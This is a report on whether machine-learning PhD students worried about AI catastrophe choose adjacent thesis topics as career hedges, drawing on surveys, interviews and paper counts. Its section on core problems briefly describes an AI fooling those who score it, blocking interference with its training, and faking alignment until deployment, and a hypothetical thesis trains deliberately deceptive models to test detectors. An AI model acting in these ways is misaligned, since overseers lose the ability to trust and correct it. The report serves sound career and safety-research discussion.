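# Safety-adjacent research topics as career hedges for machine-learning PhD students

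## The choice a doctoral student faces

Safety-adjacent research topics are established machine-learning subjects closely related to the problem of keeping very capable AI systems under control. The usual examples are adversarial robustness, fairness, uncertainty estimation and interpretability tools. Some doctoral students who worry about catastrophic risk from AI (harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death) write their theses on one of these topics. Sometimes they do so as a career hedge, since a robustness thesis can lead to a good job even if a career in catastrophic risk doesn't work out. Researchers disagree about whether this helps anyone besides the student. Some think the adjacent topics are the right place to learn to do research, or are already safety work, while others think they draw scarce researchers away from the most important problems.

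### How the degree works

A PhD in machine learning is an apprenticeship in research, and the thesis is often a few conference papers with an introduction. People who received US computer science doctorates in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral programme and 6.8 years from starting graduate school, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics. At that pace, a student who starts a doctoral programme in autumn 2026 would finish in 2032. European programmes tend to be shorter.

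The adviser strongly influences the topic, in some countries before the student arrives. Physics Today's *The intricacies of graduate adviser selection* explains that applicants at many European universities write to the supervisor or group they want to join. They therefore settle the broad subject when they apply. American departments more often admit students first and let them find an adviser later. Either way, students then publish with their advisers. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022), even the researchers who later became most independent had written 49% of their doctoral papers with their adviser, compared with 69% for the least independent group.

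Gleave, Ortega and McGowan say in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that an adviser's incentives match the student's reasonably well. Colleagues judge professors by how their students turn out, so an adviser wants the student to publish well-recognised first-author papers and get a top research job. Gleave, who founded the alignment non-profit FAR.AI after a PhD at Berkeley, adds that a student with a hands-off adviser can work on nearly anything. He also concedes that academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world impact. A supportive adviser may therefore have no view on whether the thesis makes a catastrophe less likely.

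Machine-learning researchers compete for jobs largely on their papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main annual conferences, which are peer-reviewed and play the role that journals do in other sciences. In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) counted more than 4.5 papers a year per faculty member across AI, about twice the rate of a decade earlier. Doctoral students do much of the work on these papers. *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research* (2022), a critique of research habits in language processing, argues that quantity often outweighs quality in hiring, and that applicants without several relevant papers struggle even to find a PhD adviser.

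Luck matters a good deal in whether a paper is accepted. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a portion of the submissions to two separate committees. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020), a workshop summary, reports that the results suggested a second round of reviewing would have rejected most of the accepted papers, with a 95% interval of 40 to 75%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), a later analysis of the same experiment, points out that this inconsistency affects early-career researchers most because they have few papers to average over. The natural defence is to submit more papers, so a topic that reliably yields several has some value to a student apart from its content.

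Most graduates go to companies. In the Computing Research Association (CRA)'s annual survey of North American departments, 61.7% of 2025 US computing PhD graduates whose employment was known went to industry and 32.2% to academia. For AI-relevant doctorates alone, Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives a private-sector share of 70% in 2023. Research posts at companies and universities call for publications, strong letters from known researchers, and contacts. Engineering posts can have looser requirements. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team has a rough test for its research engineers, which is whether they can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. But the vast majority of research leads, who set a team's direction, have PhDs, according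 to the same guide.

### Core problems and adjacent topics

Core problems are those that arise because a very capable AI may pursue aims its developers did not intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, explains two ways this could happen. Developers train an assistant by scoring its outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well. A capable enough system could raise its scores by fooling the people who award them, and eventually by preventing anyone from interfering with the scoring. Training could also happen to select a system that only pretends to care about the training objective and stops pretending once it is in use. Better scoring would not prevent this. Human feedback is the obvious remedy for both problems, but it becomes less effective as systems become too fast or too advanced for people to check. The core problems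 therefore include detecting deception, preventing loss of control, and overseeing systems that outperform their overseers.

An adjacent topic is an established machine-learning topic that shares methods or vocabulary with the core safety problems but that researchers usually justify on other grounds. For example, they can justify studying robustness by the risk that a self-driving car will misread a defaced stop sign, without appealing to extinction risk.

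People in the field disagree about which research counts as safety work and which is only adjacent to it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose twenty-nine research directions for their potential use against extinction risk. The first two are transparency and calibrated confidence reports, which many researchers pursue without thinking about extinction. Their criterion is whether a solution generalises: a fix for a present-day safety problem may help later if it still works on much more powerful systems, but otherwise it can give people a false sense of security. The criterion applies to individual pieces of work, so a single field can contain some that meet it and some that don't. Interpretability is hard to classify because Burden et al. treat it as one possible way to detect deceptive systems. 80,000 Hours list both interpretability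 and robustness among promising approaches, but warn newcomers that somebody will probably think their work is useless whatever they choose.

### Four adjacent fields

These fields are comparatively easy to publish in because earlier researchers have more or less settled what counts as progress. Burden et al. make the general point that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods, can attract more research by providing a better way to measure progress.

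Researchers in adversarial robustness study whether a model keeps giving the right answer when somebody alters the input to make it fail. For example, an attacker might take a photograph of a cat that a model labels correctly and look for a small alteration that changes the answer to "toaster". The attacker can shift each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which most people would hardly notice. The usual score is the share of test images that the model still gets right under strong attacks. Researchers agree on the images, the size of the permitted shift and, roughly, the attacks, so an experienced reviewer can tell fairly quickly whether a new defence beats the published numbers.

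Fairness researchers study whether a model treats groups of people differently in ways it shouldn't. For a bank's loan-approval model, one measure compares the share of applicants approved in each group. Another compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. If the groups repay at different rates, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy the second measure but not the first. Because of conflicts like this, researchers in the field have theorems to prove as well as models to adjust. They also have public datasets, several accepted measures and a specialist conference whose reviewers know the literature.

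Uncertainty estimation asks whether a model knows how likely it is to be wrong. The part of it called calibration compares confidence with accuracy: of all the scans on which a medical model reports 90% confidence in its diagnosis, about 90% should turn out as diagnosed. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

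Here acc is the fraction of predictions in the bin that were right, and conf is their average confidence. If the model above is right on 70% of the scans where it was 90% confident, that bin contributes a gap of 20 points, weighted by the bin's size. Anyone with a labelled dataset and a model that outputs probabilities can compute this in an afternoon, and a new method only has to lower the number without hurting accuracy.

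Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network when it produces an output. In one well-known study, which Burden et al. describe, Olah and colleagues traced the connections between artificial neurons in image networks and found parts that respond to curves and dog heads. Much of the publishable work involves building tools for this kind of search. For example, researchers score a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components by how much of the activity it can rebuild and how few components it needs. Researchers disagree more about measures here than in the other fields, but open models are plentiful and a small academic group can afford the experiments.

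### What makes the choice a hedge

A hedge is a choice of topic meant to pay off tolerably whether or not the student ends up working on core problems. It helps to write this down. Let $p$ be the probability, by the student's own estimate, that she ends up in core work. A core thesis is worth $C_1$ to her if she does and $C_0$ if she doesn't, and an adjacent thesis is worth $A_1$ or $A_0$. She is hedging if she thinks the core thesis would serve her better in a core career ($C_1 > A_1$) and still chooses the adjacent one because

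$$(1-p)(A_0 - C_0) > p\,(C_1 - A_1).$$

Nobody can put real numbers into this, since "worth" combines her salary, her reputation and whatever good the research does. But we can still ask her whether she would change topic if somebody guaranteed her a job on core problems. A guarantee sets $p$ to 1, so the left-hand side becomes zero and a student who is hedging would switch.

Other students with the same thesis title would answer differently. One likes the statistics of calibration and would stay because she enjoys it. Another believes that well-calibrated models make a catastrophe less likely, perhaps as much as anything she could do on deception, so for her $A_1$ is at least as large as $C_1$ and she has nothing to hedge. A third might well want to switch, but her adviser has a grant for calibration and no expertise in anything closer to the core, and a job offer for 2032 wouldn't give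 her a supervisor in 2026. Only a student who chose calibration in case a career in core work fails is hedging. Real motives are mixed, and all these students look alike from outside, so a count of thesis topics is weak evidence of why students chose them.

Unemployment is a small part of the risk that a student hedges against. In the CRA figures, 11 people out of 1,515 were without work, though the survey had no information on a further 578. Research posts are harder to get. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) concludes that the supply of doctorates largely keeps pace with demand for research faculty at leading universities and for industrial research, and that the unmet demand is in teaching-heavy universities and national security. A graduate who misses out on core work can therefore still make a comfortable living, but employers are not so short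 of researchers that she can count on getting the research job she wanted.

### One student, two theses

Hanna is an invented student at the end of her first year in an American department. She thinks AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe and would like to work on preventing it. Her adviser is well known for work on uncertainty estimation, has funding for more of it, and would tolerate a different topic. Hanna is considering two proposals.

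One topic Hanna could choose is calibration, which means studying why language models become overconfident after developers tune them on human ratings, and how to correct it. The datasets and the measure already exist. Her adviser can judge whether an idea is likely to work, which could save her a lot of time. Gleave and colleagues estimate that testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor has a sense of its promise immediately. The computer scientists in the 2022 study of advisers averaged between 3.5 and 4.1 papers during the PhD. Hanna could reasonably hope to publish that many and to get recommendation letters from people recruiters have heard of.

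She would be entering a crowded field, though. All three language-processing researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a small study, reported that reviewers expect comparisons with the best existing methods, and one described reviewers asking for larger models than a university can afford to run. Results also date quickly. Chen and colleagues put the useful life of much AI research at under seven months, and note that a paper often has too little novelty left after one rejection. For Hanna, the subject itself is a bigger problem. Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on questions whose answers somebody already knows. A model could do perfectly on all of them and still mislead its users on the one occasion when deception served its aims. She might spend her twenties getting very good at measuring something other than deception.

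The other proposal is on detecting deception. Nobody can give her a labelled collection of models that deceive of their own accord, so she would have to make deceptive models herself. She could train a model to give false answers under certain conditions, record its internal activity during true and false answers, and fit a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Then she would test the classifier on models that learned to lie in some other way. This last step matters most, because a detector that works on the model she trained may have learned to recognize only the effects of her training method. Reviewers would be right to question her about this, and she would have no standard score to cite.

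If she takes this on, she gets several years of practice on the question she cares about and a first paper that shows a safety team what she can do. She also has to keep asking how a result is supposed to reduce the risk, a skill that Gleave and colleagues think a PhD does very little to teach by default. She gives up much of the value of her adviser's judgement and probably a paper or two, although reviewers may be more receptive to such work than they were a few years ago. If she ends up outside core work, she loses only part of her investment, because training classifiers on a network's internal activity is an ordinary interpretability technique that other employers also want.

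Hanna could also work on both topics. Gleave and colleagues think the funded years leave room for two or more ambitious agendas, so she might publish on calibration first and turn to deception in her third year, when she would have a better idea of what her adviser will tolerate. But 80,000 Hours points out that students easily become tied to a topic they were never confident in. By her third year, Hanna would have code, co-authors and a small reputation in calibration, and another calibration paper would always be easier to write than a first one on deception.

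## Do worried students drift toward publishable topics?

Some students in Hanna's position probably choose the more publishable topic, but nobody has counted them. The most direct evidence is one researcher's recollection of his conversations with other academics, a few opinion surveys, and the occasional student who publicly explains a choice. Several large counts of published papers are more systematic, but they record only which topics people study, not their reasons for choosing them.

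### What academics told Marius Hobbhahn

Before co-founding Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, Marius Hobbhahn was a master's and then a doctoral student in Tübingen. As a student, he talked to other academics about AI safety whenever he could, and by 2022 he had spoken to between 100 and 200 of them. The range is wide because he included short chats and group meetings as well as long discussions and invited talks. Most were PhD students, but they ranged from bachelor's students to senior faculty. He presented a poster inviting questions about AI safety at two European events for machine-learning doctoral students, which had roughly 150 and 200 participants.

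Hobbhahn found most people more open to AI safety than he had expected, and many asked how they could contribute. He tried to suggest work close to what they already did, such as reward design for someone who trained systems by reward. But they were often more interested in making their existing topic sound like safety than in changing it much. Even people who agreed that the problem was very big, and knew they could help, rarely did anything differently. They also knew that safety work was risky for an academic, who might fail to publish or lose the respect of colleagues. Often they cared most about finding a way to combine safety with an academic career.

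Hobbhahn thought that people who relabel their research as safety want credit for working on safety and gradually persuade themselves that their research has something to do with it. He didn't think they were being cynical, and he admitted that he had done this himself at some point. When he noticed others doing it, he asked simple questions, such as what problem their research addressed and how. One reader objected that relabelling a topic didn't sound like wanting to contribute. Hobbhahn replied that some people consider other options more seriously once somebody points the habit out, though he expected most to change little.

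This account is decent evidence that doctoral students worried about how safety work would affect their careers. It is weaker evidence that they drifted toward publishable topics, because many of them already had a topic when Hobbhahn explained the risk to them. They kept their topics and changed how they described them. A student who hedges worries first and then chooses a topic. Hobbhahn himself comes closest to this of the people in the account.

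He also kept no systematic record, so nobody can say how frequently this happened. He was known as an advocate of safety, and telling him at a poster session that your robustness work was relevant to safety was an easy way to be polite. The career risk has also fallen since then, because a student today has less reason to fear that reviewers will find the whole subject strange. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, reports that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with an especially large increase between 2023 and 2024.

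Vael Gates chose people more carefully for the interviews behind *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, picking 92 of the 97 AI researchers at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. The interviews took place in early 2022 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a striking result for an hour's conversation, but a researcher can take the risk more seriously and still finish the same thesis, much as Hobbhahn described.

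Students seem more receptive to AI safety than their seniors. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* re-examines survey data in which researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research, the part of safety concerned with what AI systems aim at. Hobbhahn likewise found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he had met only a handful of professors. If the pattern is real, worried students will often have unworried advisers, and a lack of supervision may explain some theses that look like hedges.

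### A student who preferred robustness

In *Aligning Models w/o Alignment*, one student, San Joaquin (2021), gives a fairly full account of choosing an adjacent field. San Joaquin was then an undergraduate in Asia with no connections to the well-funded Western organisations that did most of the safety work. The essay presents interpretability as an important path to safe AI, then explains a preference for robustness and fairness.

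The first reason is that San Joaquin found it motivating to work against an adversary, and felt less creative at the thought of producing a slightly better explanation for a client. The second is a belief that building a defence that survives future attacks requires understanding the model well, and that this understanding should carry over to interpretability. The third is that companies already need reliable models, so funding and support existed for such work in places where safety had neither.

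None of these reasons is a career hedge. A guaranteed job on core problems would have solved the problem of access, but the interest in adversaries and the belief in robustness would have remained. The essay even mentions, disapprovingly, people who are "lazily optimizing for publications". But it is only one account, from someone who had not yet started a doctorate, and accounts like it might mislead because students who chose robustness out of enthusiasm will happily write about it, while those who chose it in case safety didn't work out have little to gain from saying so, particularly if a future employer might read it.

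San Joaquin also draws the boundary between core and adjacent topics differently. The essay treats interpretability as the direct route to safety, and robustness and fairness as neighbouring fields, whereas this report counts interpretability tools among the adjacent topics. A student who moves from fairness to interpretability has therefore moved into core safety work by San Joaquin's definition, but only from one adjacent topic to another by this report's. Any estimate of how many students drift depends on which definition is used, and interpretability is the largest category in recent counts of safety papers.

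### What published safety research consists of

The largest counts use the loosest definitions. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, trained a model to identify articles related to AI safety, security and similar concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 such articles for 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The definition is deliberately very broad and the model makes mistakes, so this is an estimate that covers related work as well as safety itself. ETO's earlier *Who cares about trust?* found 29,858 articles over five years in eighteen clusters of research on trustworthy AI. Privacy, explainability and robustness were especially prominent and fairness was also active, so adjacent fields account for much of what ETO counted.

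Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, read a much smaller set of papers more closely. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, followed references from influential papers, and excluded papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, which left 383. They then sorted these by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that still work when some of their training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which covers papers on agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and papers that discuss existential risk directly.

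This ranking is partly a result of how the review searched for papers. The database search only found papers that contained some form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians were using "robust" for methods that tolerate outliers long before AI safety was a concern. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also spread the core problems over several categories, for example by putting conflicts between an agent's goals and human preferences under a lack of control. The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research was broad in 2023, but poor evidence of how much of it concerned the core problems.

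Two counts from 2026 come closer to the distinction that matters here, because both tried to keep general reliability research out of the safety category. Both used language models to sort accepted conference papers by title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers the three main conferences from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, including those for language processing and AI ethics.

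| Subfield | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that people can't easily check) | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
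| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 (under 1%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| Everything else | 224 (10%) | 221 (10%) |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Silva's paper argues that safety research neglects racism, and stresses how little the field publishes even on the catastrophes it warns about. Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. That figure leaves out scalable oversight, which this report counts as a core problem. Oversight, deception and control together make up about 6% of Silva's safety papers and 9% of those in the other count. The true share of core work is probably higher, because some interpretability research aims to detect deception and the tables don't list it separately. The counts also leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where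 a good deal of safety research appears. Even so, a student looking through the main proceedings would find far more papers on how models work and how to attack them than on the problems that worry her.

In Silva's data, agent foundations, the most theoretical kind of safety research, grew from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total rose from 34 to 1,282. Other people joined the field and worked on other topics, so the falling share doesn't show that anyone left theory for an easier topic.

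The totals also depend heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had already sorted papers from many of the same conferences, using a broad definition that included robustness and uncertainty. Of 1,882 papers they had classified as safety, Silva, using a narrower definition, classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability research and 32% as general machine learning. A calibration thesis like the one Hanna is considering would be safety research for Roytburg and Miller and reliability research for Silva, whatever her reasons for choosing it.

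### Why the counts can't show who is hedging

Most researchers who write robustness and fairness papers never intended to work on catastrophic risk. They like the problem, want medical software to work properly, or care about discrimination. They aren't hedging, because they didn't give up work on catastrophic risk to study these topics, and they greatly outnumber the students who might be.

Suppose 1,000 students are writing theses on robustness and 50 of them are hedging. If the number of hedgers doubled, the total would rise by 5%. ETO's broad category grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about a third every year, so nobody would notice the extra 50. Likewise, if every hedger moved to deception research, robustness would still look like a thriving field with many students who could have chosen other topics.

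Most of the recent growth in safety papers has evidently come from people outside the established safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* checked the first pages and acknowledgements of safety papers for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found such a link for 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026, though by its own estimate it missed about 10% of affiliations. Some of the people without such links may be worried students with ordinary university funding. Others may have no particular view about catastrophe but have noticed that reviewers now accept papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

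A paper seldom reveals whether its author worries about extinction. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that 75% of 1,775 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences never refer to AI safety as a field. A fairness paper by a student who secretly worries about extinction would look much like these, since she has every reason to justify her work by its effect on loan applicants. Authors also often move between safety and ethics. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% of authors with at least two papers had both safety and ethics keywords. One keyword from the other list was enough to count an author as mixed, so this overstates how many people do serious work in both fields. But it does suggest that a single thesis title is a weak guide to what its author cares about.

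Relabelling is a further problem for both 2026 counts, because they depend on titles and abstracts, where authors decide how to present their work. If a researcher rewrites the introduction to an old robustness project in the language of safety, as Hobbhahn described, a classifier may well count it as a new safety paper. In a discussion of the forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter predicted that a university with a newly endowed chair in AI safety would let its professors carry on as before and "shoehorn" the words into press releases and CVs. Another argued that the need to publish pushes academics towards subproblems they can solve quickly. Neither offered data, but both described reasonable responses to the incentives. As the safety label becomes more valuable, a count of abstracts becomes a less reliable measure of how many researchers have changed what they study.

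### How to find out

A study could separate students' motives by offering guaranteed fellowships and seeing who switches topic. Researchers would record each student's topic before she applied, award the fellowships without restricting the subject, and compare recipients' next projects with those of applicants who narrowly missed out.

A fellowship alone wouldn't be enough, though. It pays for the doctorate and frees the student from her adviser's grant, but she still has to find a job afterwards, and the job is what she is hedging about. The study would need a second group who got the same fellowship and also a guaranteed post on core problems when they finished. The four reasons for choosing an adjacent topic would then lead to different results:

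| Why she chose the adjacent topic | Fellowship and a suitable supervisor | The same, plus a guaranteed core job |
|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it | Stays | Stays |
| She thinks it reduces the risk | Stays | Stays |
| Her adviser couldn't support anything else | Moves | Moves |
| She is hedging | Mostly stays | Moves |

The share of hedgers is roughly the difference between the two groups in the proportion of students who move. Researchers can't use students' choices to tell the first two kinds of student apart, so they would have to ask them, preferably before anyone knows who has won. They would also need to ask whether each student worries about catastrophic risk, because the guarantee could attract people who just want a secure job.

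Nobody appears to have published a study like this. It would be expensive, and employers are unlikely to promise jobs five years in advance to randomly chosen students. A cheaper version would ask students which choices they would make under each of the two offers, but people tend to describe themselves as braver than they are.

Existing fellowships are a poor substitute because their funders have views about topics. Open Philanthropy, for example, published a list of example research topics for its AI fellowship. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from a Georgetown research centre, based its division of safety research partly on that list. Applicants working on other topics had a reason to switch before they received any money, while those already working on a listed topic could satisfy the funder without changing anything. What fellows did later doesn't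 settle the question either, since a student could reach core work after choosing her thesis for any of the four reasons.

The most practical start may be the publicly available dataset behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. The dataset classifies all 55,794 accepted papers, including those on reliability and fairness, so a researcher could follow individual authors from one category to another. Among the safety papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, but the dataset lists funders only for papers classified as safety. It would therefore miss the funding of a student who took the money and kept working on calibration, exactly the kind of student the study needs to find. The researcher would first have to search the acknowledgements of the reliability and fairness papers as well, then work out which grants went to students and which to their advisers.

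## The case for starting in an adjacent field

The career-capital case for adjacent topics is mainly that a few years on one would make a student better at core problems later. Career capital means the skills, publications, contacts and reputation that make later work possible. Supporters think a new researcher contributes little whatever she studies, so she should spend her first years where she will learn most, and move to the core problems once she can do something useful about them. A student who accepts this argument might choose calibration over deception even if she were guaranteed a job on core problems, because she thinks calibration would prepare her better for that job.

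### Critch's two steps

Andrew Critch, who later wrote the ARCHES list of research directions with Krueger, gave an early version of this advice in an email. A correspondent had posted it by May 2018, with Critch's permission, as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. Critch was writing about AI research in general, including work that only makes systems more capable, but the advice applies equally well to adjacent topics.

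His first step is to get into a good graduate school and learn by doing research. The student should choose whatever helps her understand safety and not worry yet about contributing to it, because what she needs to learn may be quite different from what the field needs to discover. Early on she should mostly "consume" knowledge, and it's fine if she does that by writing papers that are of little use to anyone else. Hanna, for example, might write a paper on how language models come to express confidence and learn a lot from it, even if nobody who works on deception ever reads it.

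Once the student knows enough to contribute, the second step is to work directly on safety, aim for results that others in the field would find insightful, and start thinking about how those results would affect the world.

Critch insists that the student avoid telling herself that her early work might help with safety. She should do it because it "might help me personally to understand safety better", which he considers reason enough. He worried that departments would otherwise fill with people whose concern about safety reassured everyone while little relevant research got done.

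A student following Critch's advice would not count her calibration thesis as a contribution to safety, and she would expect to change topic later. A student who does count an identical thesis has no particular reason to change, since she thinks she is already working on safety. Hobbhahn met academics who preferred to redescribe their existing research as safety. Critch advised against this, though he might have been happy for a junior researcher to study the same topics.

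The condition also narrows the choice of topic. An adviser's grant and the prospect of four papers don't show that calibration would help Hanna understand safety, so she would have to say what gap in her knowledge it would fill. She could talk herself into an answer about as easily as she could persuade herself that calibration prevents catastrophes. Critch also gives no test for when a student is ready for the second step, so a cautious student could keep preparing until she graduates.

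In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch treats contributing to an area and learning from it as separate ways to help. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a doctoral student's guide published in January 2025, repeats Critch's warning against rationalising almost word for word.

### How a PhD could train research leads

Gleave and colleagues make a fuller argument for the doctorate. They want more people to become research leads, and think leads are distinguished by their skill at coming up with research ideas and picking the good ones. A doctoral student takes longer to learn to run experiments than a research engineer at a company does. But companies often set their research agendas from the top, so the engineer gets little practice in deciding what to study. The student gets more because her department expects her to come up with her own ideas.

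An adviser's quick verdicts are useful partly because the student also hears the reasons for them. Gleave recommends that she learn to predict the judgements of as many good researchers as possible, including postdocs and senior students. She will probably start to disagree with her adviser eventually, which Gleave takes as a sign that she is becoming a research lead.

Under his plan, she spends the first year or two working closely with someone who has time for her and learning to implement, run and write up experiments. The ideas can be other people's, and the projects needn't be about safety. Meanwhile she reads about safety and keeps a list of her own ideas. She then pursues the ideas on her list that bear on safety and that her adviser also thinks are strong. Over the remaining years she becomes more ambitious and tries to develop a whole research agenda. Unlike Critch's version, this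 plan would give Hanna a rough date for turning to deception.

The argument applies only to people who want to lead research, and Gleave and colleagues say that a PhD isn't the best preparation for most jobs in safety. In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave (2020) advised applicants to give more weight to the quality of a programme than to freedom to pursue topics they consider important. He acknowledged that opinions differed on this, but said that students are much more productive at the end of a PhD than at the start, so it may be better to use the early years for learning.

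Some invented numbers show what this requires. Suppose a student who works on core problems throughout a five-year PhD produces one unit of useful research in each of the first two years and three units in each of the others, for a total of 11. If she spends the first two years on an adjacent topic instead, her core work in the remaining three years must be 22% better to make up the two lost units. If she then works on core problems for another ten years at three units a year, an improvement of about 5% across all thirteen years is enough. The case for learning first is therefore much stronger for someone who expects a long career. Gleave and colleagues themselves find a PhD unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years.

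### Skills that carry over

The obvious source of the improvement is research skill. This argument assumes that much of that skill is general and that a student learns it better on an adjacent topic than on a core one.

The first assumption is plausible for much of what a PhD teaches. Gleave's 2020 guide divides technical research into software engineering, turning ideas into working models, choosing research directions, and theory. Hanna would practise the first two in much the same way on either topic. She would also pick up habits that are easy to underrate. A reader objected to Gleave and colleagues that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that some labs are like this and advised applicants to ask an adviser's students hard questions. But he thought that even a student without a stellar adviser learns to compare her method with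 a baseline, repeat each experiment with different random seeds, and report confidence intervals. He finds that safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher lacks these things remarkably often.

Gleave said it was "contentious" how well ordinary machine-learning experience prepares someone for safety research. His own answer depended on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes soon, it will probably resemble current systems, so expertise in current methods should be very useful. If it comes much later, general competence matters more than any particular method. Calibration research would give Hanna some expertise in current methods and some general competence.

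There is also a little evidence from people who made it into the field. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of interviews, found that most of the researchers had done research as undergraduates, often on something other than safety, and many called the early experience valuable. They weren't a random sample, and the interviews left out people with similar training who never reached safety work. An undergraduate project is also a smaller commitment than a thesis, since it takes months rather than years.

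It is harder to show that a student learns these skills better on an adjacent topic, since she could also learn about baselines and random seeds while studying deception. One reader of Gleave and colleagues made roughly this point, arguing that doctoral students spend most of their time on research, so ideally they should spend it on safety, and that a PhD in an unrelated field is a much greater sacrifice. The best reply is that students may find better supervision in an adjacent field. Richard Ngo writes in *AGI safety career advice* that the best mentors may work outside alignment, although he wants students to make sure that their adviser would welcome research relevant to it. Gleave likewise warned in 2020 that mentorship was often more limited at internships in beneficial AI because the field was so new.

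This argument is much weaker if a student can find a good supervisor for a core topic. It still applies somewhat to Hanna, whose adviser is an expert on calibration and would merely tolerate a thesis on deception.

### Papers, degrees and a hearing

An adjacent topic may also give the student a better publication record, but this helps her only if employers and colleagues value that record even when they care about a different topic.

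People in the field disagree about how much a PhD matters to employers. Gleave wrote in 2020 that many organisations still insisted on one, and named OpenAI and Google Brain among the most flexible companies. *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, a 2022 forum post, attributes the high share of doctorates among people who lead alignment research partly to "naked credentialism", citing DeepMind and Google Brain as examples. The two accounts of Google Brain are hard to reconcile unless its policy changed in those two years, so both are probably best read as impressions. 80,000 Hours are more positive about the degree, and think that someone who could get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD would be on track to become a research lead.

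*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctoral programme in Germany, takes the opposite view. The writer calls machine learning and AI safety "very non-credentialist", because employers want to see good work and don't much care about degrees. The leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, for example, have no graduate degree. These examples show that a PhD isn't necessary, but not how many people without one tried for similar jobs and failed. The writer also grants that professors need the degree, that it adds credibility in governance, and that it could help people rise in some organisations.

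Both sides more or less agree that papers are useful evidence of research ability, which even an employer who ignores degrees still needs. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* argues that degrees matter more for competitive positions but that very good papers serve the same function. Professors use papers this way too. In *Throwback Thursday*, Raffel describes how tempting it is to take on students who have already published at top conferences, even though he thinks peer review is a poor guide to quality.

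Most of this dispute is therefore about whether to do a PhD at all, and has little bearing on the thesis topic. Hanna would earn the same degree with a thesis on deception. A calibration thesis helps her with employers only if it brings more papers or stronger letters, and a safety team might learn more from one good paper on deception than from three on calibration. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* also stresses that applicants should prove they care about the work, which is harder with a thesis on something else.

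A publication record might matter more to colleagues who are sceptical about safety. Gleave and colleagues argue that a student who learns to write and defend conference papers will be better able to influence other machine-learning researchers and persuade them that safety is important. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* describes this as "kind of a trade" in which she works on something the research community cares about, and the community is more likely to listen when she raises her own concerns. Safety researchers may need that attention because many work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, they escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

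The trade works only if researchers who respect Hanna's calibration papers also take her more seriously on deception, and they may not. She must also still want to work on deception. The 2025 guide warns that a student can absorb other people's priorities without questioning them. After four years of writing what reviewers like, Hanna might sincerely believe that calibration was the important problem all along.

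### Insurance against being wrong

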